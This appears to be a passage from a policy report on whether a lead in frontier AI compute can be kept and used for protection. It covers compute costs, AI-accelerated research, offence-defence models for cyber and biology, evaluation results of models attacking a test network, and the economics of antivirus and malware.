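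Hutcheson concludes in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* that finance is unlikely to be the first thing to stop the growth of frontier compute, based on Anthropic's expansion. That may be right for the next year or two, but Anthropic has already made commitments that depend on much more growth. The Information counted $517 billion of compute deals for the company, as cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. That sum would cover about 13 years of spending at Anthropic's third-quarter rate.

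Even if funding continues, some of it goes to the leader's rivals. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was well ahead of Anthropic in compute in 2025, but Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing faster. A leader that starts with 2.3 times its rival's compute, and triples its spending every year while the rival quadruples its own, loses its advantage in less than three years. Customers funded both OpenAI's lead and Anthropic's progress in catching up, because they buy what is useful to them and have no particular reason to keep any one company ahead.

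Being early can also bring losses beyond spending on compute. According to Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), the first country or company to adopt advanced AI gets the benefits sooner but also bears the first accidents, misuse and disruption. One that adopts it later and manages those risks better could end up with larger net benefits. A rival might therefore be able to afford the next round of spending more easily than a defender in the lead.

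### Research done by AI

A lead might also widen without a matching rise in spending. If AI systems do much of the work of improving AI, the leader's better systems also make it better at research, and its private methods could improve faster than everyone else's. In the illustration, shared methods improve 2.4-fold a year. If the leader's AI fitted two years of that progress into one, about a 5.8-fold improvement, and the leader kept the extra gains secret, its lead would lengthen by about four months every year on the same relative budget.

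A fixed time lag can also become a much larger gap in capability. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models an 18-month stretch from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Progress accelerates over that stretch. By the paper's equations, a rival who always stayed three months behind the leader would trail by about 4% of the total distance after the first three months and by half of it at the end.

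Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, argues in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that a company a few months ahead when AI matches human AI researchers could soon have systems vastly more powerful than any competitor's. Everyone else might then have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude". Such a lead would solve the leader's cost problem but leave the public dependent on a single company's good behaviour.

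In November 2026 OpenAI released data that bear on whether such an acceleration has begun. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that publishing the record would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses the results for METR. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

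The break has a more ordinary explanation. *gw's Shortform* (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president had described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this reading, the company fixed a problem, applied a backlog of human ideas and then used computing power it had been unable to exploit, which would produce much the same curve. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports another possibility, raised by the philosopher Toby Ord, that the shape is an artefact of measurement. The post calls this unlikely, but possible because the test sample was small.

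Loss also doesn't translate simply into ability. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, that 22-point gap represents about a year and a half of progress that the loss curve would miss. A sevenfold change in the slope of loss therefore can't be read as a sevenfold change in the speed of AI progress.

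METR's assessment of Anthropic is more direct evidence. It found that capabilities there improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). METR thinks AI is probably the main reason the faster pace has continued, though Anthropic removed METR's reasons for thinking so from the public version of the assessment.

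Cotra works out how much help the researchers must be getting. Progress comes from both more training compute and better methods, so doubling the overall pace through methods alone requires them to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute for experiments doesn't grow faster, the labour input must rise by the square of that speed-up, or about four to nine times. Each discovery also makes the next one harder, so the help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for the present is tenfold, and Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

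However, the compute for experiments may also have grown. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with faster researchers has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. Counting that increase lowers AI's share of the acceleration from METR's estimate of 80% to less than half. If so, much of the growth that seems to come from the lead itself was bought with more compute.

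A third reading is that the acceleration was Anthropic catching up. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did, which would be an example of diffusion. The think tank IFP adds that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up in the field as a whole as of August 2026, and that full automation might only sustain the existing trend.

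Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the supposed feedback loop into three steps: better models provide more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The METR findings make the first step look much stronger than Davidson had thought. They provide little evidence about the second, because a shortage of compute for experiments could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Davidson now considers acceleration more likely but thinks it "could still go either way".

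For a defender, the more important limitation is that METR compared Anthropic with its own past. A company can double its speed without gaining on its rivals if they do the same. Cotra notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. Automated research may be making the whole field faster. If so, the same lag now costs more under the formula. There is no public evidence yet that automated research has widened the gap between the leaders.

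### Limits to the spending

The cost can't keep growing at its present rate for long. If Anthropic's spending of $40 billion or so a year kept quadrupling annually, it would reach about $2.6 trillion in three years, while Epoch AI puts all AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year. The leading companies have outgrown the industry by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute, but once they have most of it, they can only grow as fast as the total. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* shows that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, half the growth rate of frontier training compute.

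Time is another constraint. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and expects frontier developers to reach that length around 2027. They could compensate by using more chips at once, but a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build.

If compute growth slowed, a leader would need a smaller compute advantage to keep the same lead. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models capability growth as proportional to compute growth, so the frontier slows when compute does. If training compute grew 2.5-fold a year and methods still improved 2.4-fold, $G$ would fall to 6. A leader with 12 times its rival's compute would then be nearly 17 months ahead instead of 12.

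That assumes the limits affect both sides equally, and the leader is likely to meet them first. If the leader's effective compute grew only 6-fold a year while the follower's still grew 12-fold, its advantage would halve every year, and a 12-fold lead would be gone in about three and a half years. A slowdown at the frontier also wouldn't keep any fixed capability out of followers' reach. If the cost of training a model to a given level of capability kept falling 3.6-fold a year, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $22 million in three years.

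## When being ahead gives protection

A defender that can maintain a lead still has to use it for protection, and how much it helps depends on the kind of attack. A defender can fall behind and remain safe against some attacks, but needs an ever longer lead against others.

### What the balance measures

The offence-defence balance, or the relative ease of attack and defence, is an idea from the study of war between states that scholars have since applied to hacking. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, make it more precise. If an attacker invests $A$ and a defender invests $D$, the attacker can expect a degree of success

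$$E[S] = F(A, D)$$

Analysts can read the balance from this function by fixing the degree of success and finding the spending ratio the attacker needs to reach it, or by fixing the ratio and finding how well the attacker does.

An older definition treats the balance as one number, which is 3:1 if an attacker has to spend $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe object that this assumes the same ratio at every budget, so that $6 million would be just enough against $2 million. But a wall along half a border does little good, because an army can go round it, and completing it may keep the army out. France never extended the Maginot Line, its chain of forts facing Germany, along the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940.

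The balance also depends on what people count. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) mentions money, damage, political leverage and even the nuisance of remembering thirty passwords. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), doubts that a single definition of the balance is feasible or even desirable. For the price of a lead, the relevant measure is how much the defender has to spend when the attacker spends more.

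### Attackers gain first, defenders later

Garfinkel and Dafoe's main example is the search for flaws in software. Suppose a program has $N$ flaws, each unit of effort finds one of them, and the two sides search independently. An attacker can use a flaw only if the defender hasn't found it too. The expected number of usable flaws is then

$$E[S] = \min(A, N) \times \frac{N - \min(D, N)}{N}$$

When an attacker and a defender put equal effort into finding flaws, more investment on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. In a program with ten flaws, if each side finds one, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws, since the two have probably found different ones. If each finds five, the attacker can expect 2.5. At eight each, the number falls to 1.6, and at ten it is zero because the defender has found every flaw.

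The same formula shows that a lead can give little protection. Suppose the program has 1,000 flaws and the defender always finds ten times as many as the attacker.

| Attacker finds | Defender finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 9 |
| 50 | 500 | 25 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0 |

The defender has a tenfold advantage in every row, but in the first row it has still missed nine of the ten flaws the attacker has found. Its safety depends much more on the share of all flaws it has found than on the ratio between the two sides.

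The model leaves out the tendency of attackers and defenders with similar AI tools to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. It also assumes that no new flaws appear, which is harder to justify. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, point out that new features, suppliers' changes and new employees all create openings, and that even repairs can introduce flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defence to win in the long run only if defenders can find most of their flaws faster than new ones arrive. The defender would then have to keep spending permanently, but the amount would depend mostly on how fast its own software changed and wouldn't have to rise every time an attacker got a bigger budget.

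### Three cost patterns

If a defender wants to hold expected damage constant while the attacker's effort grows, the defender's costs can grow more slowly than the attacker's, at the same rate, or faster. Each case has a simple example.

Suppose a program has ten flaws, and the defender wants the attacker to have only one usable flaw on average. Once the defender has found nine, further effort by the attacker achieves nothing.

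By an old military rule of thumb, a defending army can hold a border against a force three times its size. But it has to grow at the same rate as the attacker, so if the attacker doubles its force, the defender has to double its own.

**Faster.** A warship fires interceptors at incoming missiles. Garfinkel and Dafoe take a standard model in which each interceptor destroys its target with probability $P$ and each missile that gets through hits with probability $Q$:

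$$E[S] = Q \times A \times (1-P)^{D/A}$$

Let $P$ be one half and $Q$ be one. Against two missiles, the ship needs one interceptor per missile to bring the expected number of hits down to one. Against eight, it needs three per missile, or 24 in all.

The table gives the effort the defender needs. The lead in brackets comes from the formula in the previous section, assuming that effort means effective compute and that the attacker's effective compute grows 12-fold a year.

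| Attacker's effort | Finding flaws | Holding a border | Stopping missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 (4 months ahead) | 0.7 (5 months behind) | 2 (level) |
| 4 | 7.5 (3 months ahead) | 1.3 (5 months behind) | 8 (3 months ahead) |
| 8 | 8.8 (about level) | 2.7 (5 months behind) | 24 (5 months ahead) |
| 16 | 9 (3 months behind) | 5.3 (5 months behind) | 64 (7 months ahead) |

Effective compute does not stop missiles, so the leads in months are only a way to compare the patterns. The defender looking for flaws needs a lead at first but can later do without one. The ship needs an ever longer lead, though each doubling of the attack adds less to it. The army needs no lead, because ground combat favours the defender and the army needs only a third of the attacker's effort. If it needed ten times the attacker's effort, it would have to stay 11 months ahead permanently.

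Unlike the ship's defender, the software's defender can close every opening, because a program has a limited number of flaws at any one time. A ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors because they get in one another's way. Encryption fits the software pattern especially well, because a slightly longer key adds very little work for its user and a great deal for a codebreaker. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave several other cases for later work, including attacks that trick people into giving up passwords and attacks with pathogens.

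### Do defenders have to succeed every time?

A common argument is that defenders are bound to lose because they have to protect everything all the time, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. It appears in the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid assessment by a group of American experts. Even if a defender's lead lets it stop 99% of attacks, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

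But getting through once is rarely enough. Lohn collected nine arguments that hacking favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders. One of the arguments for defenders is that attackers have to penetrate every layer of defence. AISI's older simulated attack has 32 steps, and an attacker who succeeds at each step 90% of the time would complete all 32 only about 3% of the time.

Layers help less as attackers become more reliable. An attacker with a 99% chance of success at each step would complete the whole chain 72% of the time. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish that simulation, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

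An attacker who fails can also try again unless somebody notices, so detection may be the defender's best response. If every step carried a 5% risk of discovery and a single discovery ended the attack, the defender would catch about 80% of 32-step attacks before they finished.

Defenders also decide how to build the network. Even without a better AI model than the attacker's, they can reduce the damage from a break-in by separating the network's parts, limiting what each user can reach and keeping backups.

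All these replies depend on defenders making the effort. Murphy and Stone argue that many organisations don't, often because they expect attackers to ignore them. They cite a British government survey in which only 40% of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires users to prove their identity with something besides a password. That neglect could make sense while attacks needed scarce human experts. Criminals won't spend $10,000 attacking a small firm that would pay a $2,000 ransom, but they will if the attack costs $200.

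### A test without active defenders

AISI has since measured the cost of attacking a better-protected network. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that follows many standard defensive practices and has no deliberately planted way in. It published the first results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

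| OpenAI model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. Nobody helped the models during the runs.

The conditions favoured the attacker. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration mistake gave them a better starting position than AISI intended. The network had automatic protection software, but no person or AI system was responding to alarms. It was also small, with no cloud services and no real users. However, AISI thinks bigger budgets or human guidance could improve the models' results.

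The test therefore measures the cost of the attack but shows little about the balance between attacker and defender, because it left out detection and response, which are among the defender's main advantages. A good security team might have stopped some of these runs, though how many is unknown.

The price is more worrying for organisations without such a team. If open models stay 4 to 7 months behind in hacking, anyone could download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by about the middle of 2027, though it could take longer. Before that happens, defenders will need to have fixed the vulnerabilities that such a model can find.

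### The time it takes to install a fix

A model that finds a flaw protects nobody until someone has written, tested and installed a fix. In the survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 32% of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and some of those presumably don't follow it.

For *The Attack of the Clones* (2015), Antonio Nappa and colleagues studied five years of data from 8.4 million computers. They found that for the typical flaw, at most 14% of vulnerable machines had the repair by the time a working attack appeared. Programs that updated themselves did better, and automatic updating is more common now.

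A simple calculation shows how this affects the value of a lead. Suppose a repair is ready at the start of a lead of $L$ months, and half of the remaining vulnerable machines install it every $h$ months. The share still exposed when attackers catch up is

$$2^{-L/h}$$

With a six-month lead and $h$ equal to two months, 12.5% of machines are still exposed. If installation goes twice as fast, the figure falls to 1.6%. Doubling the lead to a year would have the same effect, but at the growth rate used above, the leader would need 12 times its rival's effective compute instead of 3.5 times. Getting people to install updates faster is likely to be much cheaper.

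The defender's window can be shorter than its lead. Once a published repair has revealed a flaw, as in the Firefox case, the window lasts only until users install the repair.

Better AI doesn't automatically speed up installation. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports several reasons given by Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Automated tools do well when success is easy to recognise. An attacker can easily tell whether an attack worked, but defensive work often has no clear sign of success. A failed attack also usually does the attacker little harm, whereas a faulty repair can shut down the system it was meant to protect. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for the result.

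Developers are also fixing more flaws. In a speech on 3 November 2026, reported in Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), the head of the NCSC said that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. Linux runs much of the internet. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks on such flaws.

Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the agency attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to freely available hacking software, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. None of the weaknesses the attackers used was new. The leading companies still had better models than these attackers, but this did not protect organisations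 that had left old weaknesses open. This is fairly direct evidence that the fourth premise, that protection arrives in time, can be false even while the lead is maintained.

### Two assessments of AI and hacking

The National Academies expect AI to favour attackers in the near term and think it may favour defenders later. Attackers can use AI to find flaws and prepare attacks in fewer, faster steps. Defenders find it harder to speed up their work because they have to coordinate several teams and avoid breaking systems that people rely on.

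In the longer term, the experts think defenders could use AI to check and repair their systems continuously. This would work better the more defenders could see of their own networks, and attackers would find that visibility hard to match even with an equally good model. Limits on access to the best models might give defenders time to make this change, but the experts doubt these limits would last. In Galvin's *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), Paul England, one of the authors, says the main task is to "shorten the interval between these two regimes".

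The forecast follows a similar pattern to Garfinkel and Dafoe's, but for a different reason. In their model, the attacker's early advantage comes from flaws the defender hasn't found yet. The National Academies put more weight on slow organisations. If they are right, a model that is better at finding flaws won't bring the phase that favours defenders much closer unless organisations also repair them faster. The experts acknowledge that there is no widely accepted way to measure these capabilities, and they give no date for the change.

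CSET is less willing to forecast a winner because it concludes that attackers and defenders have too many different goals for one answer to cover. AI could take over defensive tasks that currently overwhelm people, but it will also make computer systems larger and more complex, and AI components are often vulnerable. CSET thinks defenders could gain more than attackers if AI does those tasks reliably and defenders keep up with the faster discovery of flaws. Defenders could then use their ability to slow attackers down, but CSET calls their advantage "far from guaranteed".

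### Why biology is slower

The people who argued with Toner also hoped that a newer model could produce vaccines against viruses engineered with an older one. A lead in AI may gain much less time against such viruses. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, within days of the publication of the virus's genome, so a model that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved a few days. American regulators authorised it on 18 December, after 11 months of testing and preparation for manufacture, by which time more than 1.6 million people had died of the disease worldwide.

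AI might shorten some of the other stages, for instance by helping to choose candidates more likely to pass their trials. But a trial has to follow people long enough to see whether a vaccine is safe and works. A company can copy a software repair a million times for almost nothing, but it has to manufacture every dose of a vaccine, and somebody has to inject it. An international programme aims to have vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. An outbreak that kept doubling every week would grow almost 20,000-fold in that time.

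Attackers also face physical delays. Murphy and Stone note that making a biological weapon requires access to a laboratory, while a hacker needs only a laptop. The need for a laboratory protects people whether or not the defender has the better model.

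## Malware and antivirus: a race paid for every year

Defenders can in principle find every flaw in a program, but attackers can always write more malware, which is software written to do harm. Antivirus companies have defended ordinary computers against it since the late 1980s. They have had far more money and data than most of the criminals they face, but their customers have still had to pay for protection every year.

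### Why no detector is perfect

Fred Cohen, a graduate student at the University of Southern California, showed early on that antivirus work could never be finished. He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. In *Cure of Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1984) then proved by contradiction that no program can correctly decide, for every other program, whether it is a virus.

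1. Suppose a perfect detector exists. Given any program, it answers "virus" or "not a virus" and is never wrong.
2. Someone can then write a new program that runs the detector on the new program itself.
3. If the answer is "virus", the new program does nothing. It infects nothing, so it isn't a virus, and the detector was wrong.
4. If the answer is "not a virus", the new program infects others. It is a virus, and the detector was wrong again.
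5. The detector is wrong either way, so no perfect detector can exist.

The proof holds however much computing power the detector has, so a defender can't get around it by building a better model. Watching what programs do doesn't help either, because legitimate programs can also fit Cohen's definition of a virus. A compiler, which turns a programmer's code into a working program, fits it because it can compile a new version of itself. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur list several other problems in malware analysis that no program can solve in every case.

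However, the proof does not rule out detectors that make some mistakes, and Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, writes that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless". A detector that called every program a virus would never miss one, but it would make the computer unusable. Cohen suggested accepting some false alarms and some missed viruses to catch a large number. Defenders can build a detector for any particular virus, but attackers can then write a new virus that gets past it.

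Cohen expected viruses and defences to coexist, with each virus able to damage only part of a system and each defence able to stop only some viruses. One defence in the 1984 text depended on a capability gap and would have lasted only until AI improved. To protect a login program from a compiler secretly built to tamper with it, the defender would rewrite the program so thoroughly that the "best AI program of the day" couldn't recognise it in the time available.

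### From signatures to monitoring

The first antivirus products searched files for signatures, which are patterns of code taken from known malware. Checking for a signature takes little computing power and rarely causes a false alarm. But the antivirus company first needs a sample of the malware, which usually means somebody has already been attacked. It then has to analyse the sample and send the new signature to every customer, which in the early years meant posting floppy disks.

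During the 1990s antivirus companies added heuristics, rules that look for suspicious features. These could catch new malware but also produced more false alarms, which can disable programs that a business needs. From the late 2000s, customers' computers could check unfamiliar files against the company's servers, so a discovery on one machine could soon protect the others. The company now had to run those servers day and night. Machine learning later replaced much of the rule-writing, but the models need retraining as malware changes.

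Over roughly the past decade, many businesses have also bought endpoint detection and response (EDR). It records what programs do on a computer and alerts staff to signs of an attack, so they can stop an intruder who has already got in. Product testers have followed the market, and AVLab's *Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test* (2026) added an EDR product from Elastic in its January round. EDR is expensive because people have to judge the alerts. It also needs deep access to the machine, so a fault in it can crash the whole computer. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a large EDR company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

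Antivirus companies mostly kept their older methods when they added newer ones. If a company stopped checking for old malware, that malware would work again, so the company has to maintain much of what it has already built.

In 2014 Symantec was the largest antivirus company, but Brian Dye, one of its senior vice presidents, told the Wall Street Journal that antivirus, its original product, "is dead" and that the company did not think of it as a moneymaker. Most specialists agreed that antivirus had lost its leading role seven or eight years earlier, according to *No, anti-virus software isn't dead (yet)* (Hackett, 2014).

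Dye estimated that antivirus caught 45% of attacks, which means it missed 55%. PBS reported this alongside a finding by RedSocks, a Dutch malware-detection company, that antivirus had missed just over 25% of malicious files in early 2014. Both figures can be right, because Dye's is a share of attacks and RedSocks's is a share of files, and an attacker doesn't always need a malicious file. Neither figure measures how much damage antivirus prevented.

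Both companies also had other products to sell. ChannelWeb's *Symantec admits anti-virus is dead* describes how Symantec was reinventing itself as the industry moved from protection towards detection and response. Antivirus still supplied 40% of Symantec's revenue, according to PBS.

### What malware counts measure

The German testing company AV-TEST keeps one of the world's largest malware collections. In the table, the daily average for 2015 is based on AV-TEST's *Current risk scenario* (2016), the one for 2016 on G DATA's *Malware trends 2017* (2017), which quotes AV-TEST's count, and those for 2017 and 2018 on AV-TEST's *Heightened threat scenario* (2019). The 2022 figure is from AV-TEST's website, and the 2025 figure is from Kaspersky's *The number of the year*.

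| Year | New malicious files a day | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 394,000 | AV-TEST |
| 2016 | 347,000 | AV-TEST |
| 2017 | 337,000 | AV-TEST |
| 2018 | 377,000 | AV-TEST |
| 2022 | over 450,000 | AV-TEST |
| 2025 | 500,000 | Kaspersky |

The industry had to automate because of the volume of new files. At ten minutes per file, keeping up with the 2015 rate would have required about 8,200 analysts working eight hours a day, seven days a week.

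The figures also show that the workload stopped growing so quickly. The fall in 2016 was the first since AV-TEST began counting. Between 2015 and 2025 the daily figure rose by about a quarter, though the two companies' counts may not be comparable. AV-TEST's *Malware* page, for instance, includes programs that are merely unwanted. The page still gives the figure of 450,000 that it gave in April 2022, so it can't be used to measure the trend since then.

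A count of files is a poor guide to the number of threats. The antivirus company G DATA instead groups samples by properties of their code, and its *Well-disguised attacks* (2020) reports 4.9 million samples for all of 2019, about as many as AV-TEST was then registering every two weeks. More than 408,000 of them were versions of a single piece of ransomware, GandCrab, which locks a victim's files and demands payment. AV-TEST notes that many samples are active only briefly and that few pose a permanent threat.

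Large counts can even do harm. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, a 2012 study by Anderson, Barton and colleagues, argues that a small number of gangs were behind many of the incidents, but inflated numbers led some police forces to think the problem was too big and scattered to tackle.

### Defences that cost more than the crimes

Anderson and colleagues did the study after Britain's Ministry of Defence asked them which figures on cybercrime it could trust. They estimated criminals' earnings, victims' losses and spending on defence separately. These are some of their worldwide estimates of the annual cost of dealing with infected computers and the crimes those computers support.

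| Cost | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Users cleaning up infected machines | $10 billion |
| Companies' general defences | $10 billion |
| Antivirus software | $3.4 billion |
| Software makers repairing flaws | $1 billion |
| Law enforcement | $0.4 billion |

Many of the figures are rough. Anderson and colleagues warn that their figure for companies' defences is probably right only to an order of magnitude. The estimate that the world spent $3.4 billion on antivirus also fits badly with PBS's report that antivirus made up 40% of Symantec's revenue. The study puts Symantec's turnover at $6 billion, and 40% of that would be $2.4 billion, or about 70% of the world total. Either $3.4 billion is too low or the 40% included other products.

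The criminals' costs were tiny by comparison. Some specialised in infecting computers to order, charging $130 per thousand machines in the United States and as little as $3 in China. Anderson and colleagues calculate that if these specialists infected 50 million machines a year at an average of $50 per thousand, their total turnover would be $2.5 million, less than a thousandth of the amount spent on antivirus alone.

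Even so, the defenders didn't keep the criminals out. About 88% of British households with broadband had some antivirus protection in 2010, but two independent estimates suggest that about a million households, or 6% of subscribers, had a computer at some point that year in a botnet, a network of infected machines that a criminal controls remotely. A spending advantage of a thousand to one bought only partial protection, mainly because the defenders had to cover hundreds of millions of machines while the criminals could infect whichever ones were easiest.

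The botnet behind a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while spam prevention probably cost more than $1 billion. Anderson and colleagues conclude that society should spend less on antivirus and firewalls and much more on catching criminals.

Most of the same researchers repeated the study in 2019 as *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* and reached the same conclusion. Phones had replaced PCs as the main consumer device and many services had moved to the cloud, but the new computer crimes still cost a typical citizen tens of cents a year, and defending against them and payment fraud still cost tens of dollars.

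The defences may still have been worth the money. A reader of Schneier's (2019) summary of the results, *The Cost of Cybercrime*, asked how much people would lose without any defences, which nobody knows. Suppose losses would be $100 without protection, and spending $10 cuts them to $1. The defence would cost ten times the remaining loss but still save $89 overall. The better argument for police work is that a few gangs did so much of the damage. If one botnet sends a third of the world's spam, arresting its owners is likely to achieve more than another round of filtering.

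Total security spending has grown a great deal since then. Anderson and colleagues cite reports of around $20 billion for the whole information security industry. Cybersecurity Ventures' *The cost of cybercrime is always rising*, a promotional source, quotes a forecast of more than $124 billion from the research firm Gartner, apparently for 2019. The two totals are hard to compare because they probably cover different products and services. Companies also had many more computers and much more online business to protect by 2019, so the increase doesn't show that each threat became more expensive to stop.

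Estimates of total losses are no better. *Sizing cybercrime* (2015) sums up the state of knowledge as "we still don't know, but we're working on it". It also quotes Ross Anderson's advice to give the police the money now spent on measuring cybercrime.

### Why the race stayed affordable

Antivirus companies compete for customers, but they have shared malware samples with one another since the early years. Each company can therefore protect its customers against attacks that only its rivals' customers have suffered. Automation makes each sample cheap to analyse, and protecting another million customers against it then costs very little. Microsoft includes antivirus in Windows, and several companies give it to households free and recover the cost from business customers.

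Safer platforms removed some of the work. Phones mostly run programs from an app store whose owner can check and remove them, so users have less need to judge unfamiliar files. Cohen's proof doesn't rule this out, because the owner can refuse any program it is unsure about. Anderson and colleagues foresaw this move in 2012 and worried about its drawbacks, including less freedom for users, less innovation and more market power for the platform's owner.

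Old malware remained common on cheap connected devices such as cameras. Mirai, which became notorious in 2016, still made up 41% of the malicious code AV-TEST found for such devices in 2018. Most of these devices have no antivirus and rarely receive security fixes.

Criminals' limited profits may have mattered most. People who want money have no reason to destroy the computers that earn it, and in 2012 a hijacked computer earned a botnet owner at most about 50 cents a year. Extortion could have paid better, but Anderson and colleagues considered it hard to get away with because victims and police could trace the payments.

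Cryptocurrency made the money harder to follow. *Plus Ça Change* (Clayton, 2019) puts criminals' income from ransomware at $16 million for 2015 to 2017, with victims' losses several orders of magnitude higher. By 2023 victims were paying more than $1 billion a year, according to the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis, though payments fell by about a third in 2024. So the conclusion that new computer crimes cost people only cents is out of date. The same kind of break-in became far more profitable because criminals had a new way to collect payment, not because antivirus had got worse, and a lead in detection could not have prevented that.

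Governments also don't need their attacks to make a profit. Western governments attribute the 2017 worm WannaCry to North Korea and NotPetya, from the same year, to Russia. Clayton estimates that the two worms together caused perhaps $1 billion to $2 billion of damage.

### When more monitoring only adds work

AV-TEST attributes the rise in new malware in 2018 to better protection, which apparently forced criminals to produce new versions faster. If that is right, the defenders' own success caused some of the growth in their workload.

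*Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, models this kind of contest between a regulator and a firm. The regulator chooses how well to monitor, and the firm chooses whether to do something harmful. If the regulator catches and punishes it, the firm can stop or pay to redesign the violation so that the regulator has to detect it again. Because the penalties are limited, the contest can settle into one of three patterns: the firm complies from the start, it does harm until it is caught and then stops, or it keeps redesigning indefinitely.

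A much simpler version of the contest, with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. A violator earns $g$ a day until the defender catches it after $T$ days. Being caught costs it a penalty $s$, and a new version costs $k$. The first version is free, and each replacement works at once. Starting pays if $gT > s$, and continuing after being caught pays if

$$gT > k + s$$

Let $g$ be $100, $s$ be $100 and $k$ be $300. The violator then keeps going whenever detection takes more than four days.

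| Days to detection | Violator's response | Detections a year | Days of harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Redesigns every time | 18 | 365 |
| 10 | Redesigns every time | 37 | 365 |
| 5 | Redesigns every time | 73 | 365 |
| 3 | Stops once caught | 1 | 3 |
| ½ | Never starts | 0 | 0 |

Going from 20 days to five quadruples the defender's detections but prevents no harm. Jin and colleagues find the same kind of threshold in their model, where investment in AI monitoring may only increase the workload until it crosses the threshold and can end the cycle of redesign.

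AI can also make redesign cheaper, so the defender has to monitor more closely. If $k$ in the example fell to $100, the violator would continue unless the defender caught it within two days. A defender who took three days would go from one detection a year to about 120. The defender could respond by detecting violations faster, or the police could raise the penalty from $100 to $300, which would restore the old four-day limit. Anderson and colleagues' proposal to spend more on catching criminals would work this way. Clayton judged in 2019 that criminals didn't expect to be caught and were mostly right, which means that $s$ was close to zero.

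The model does not fit malware exactly. A regulator knows which firm it is dealing with, whereas most malware authors are anonymous. Faster detection also does some good below the threshold, because each version reaches fewer people before antivirus products recognise it. But a related law article, *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI*, extends the reasoning to phishing, robocalls and investment scams, which seem close to malware.

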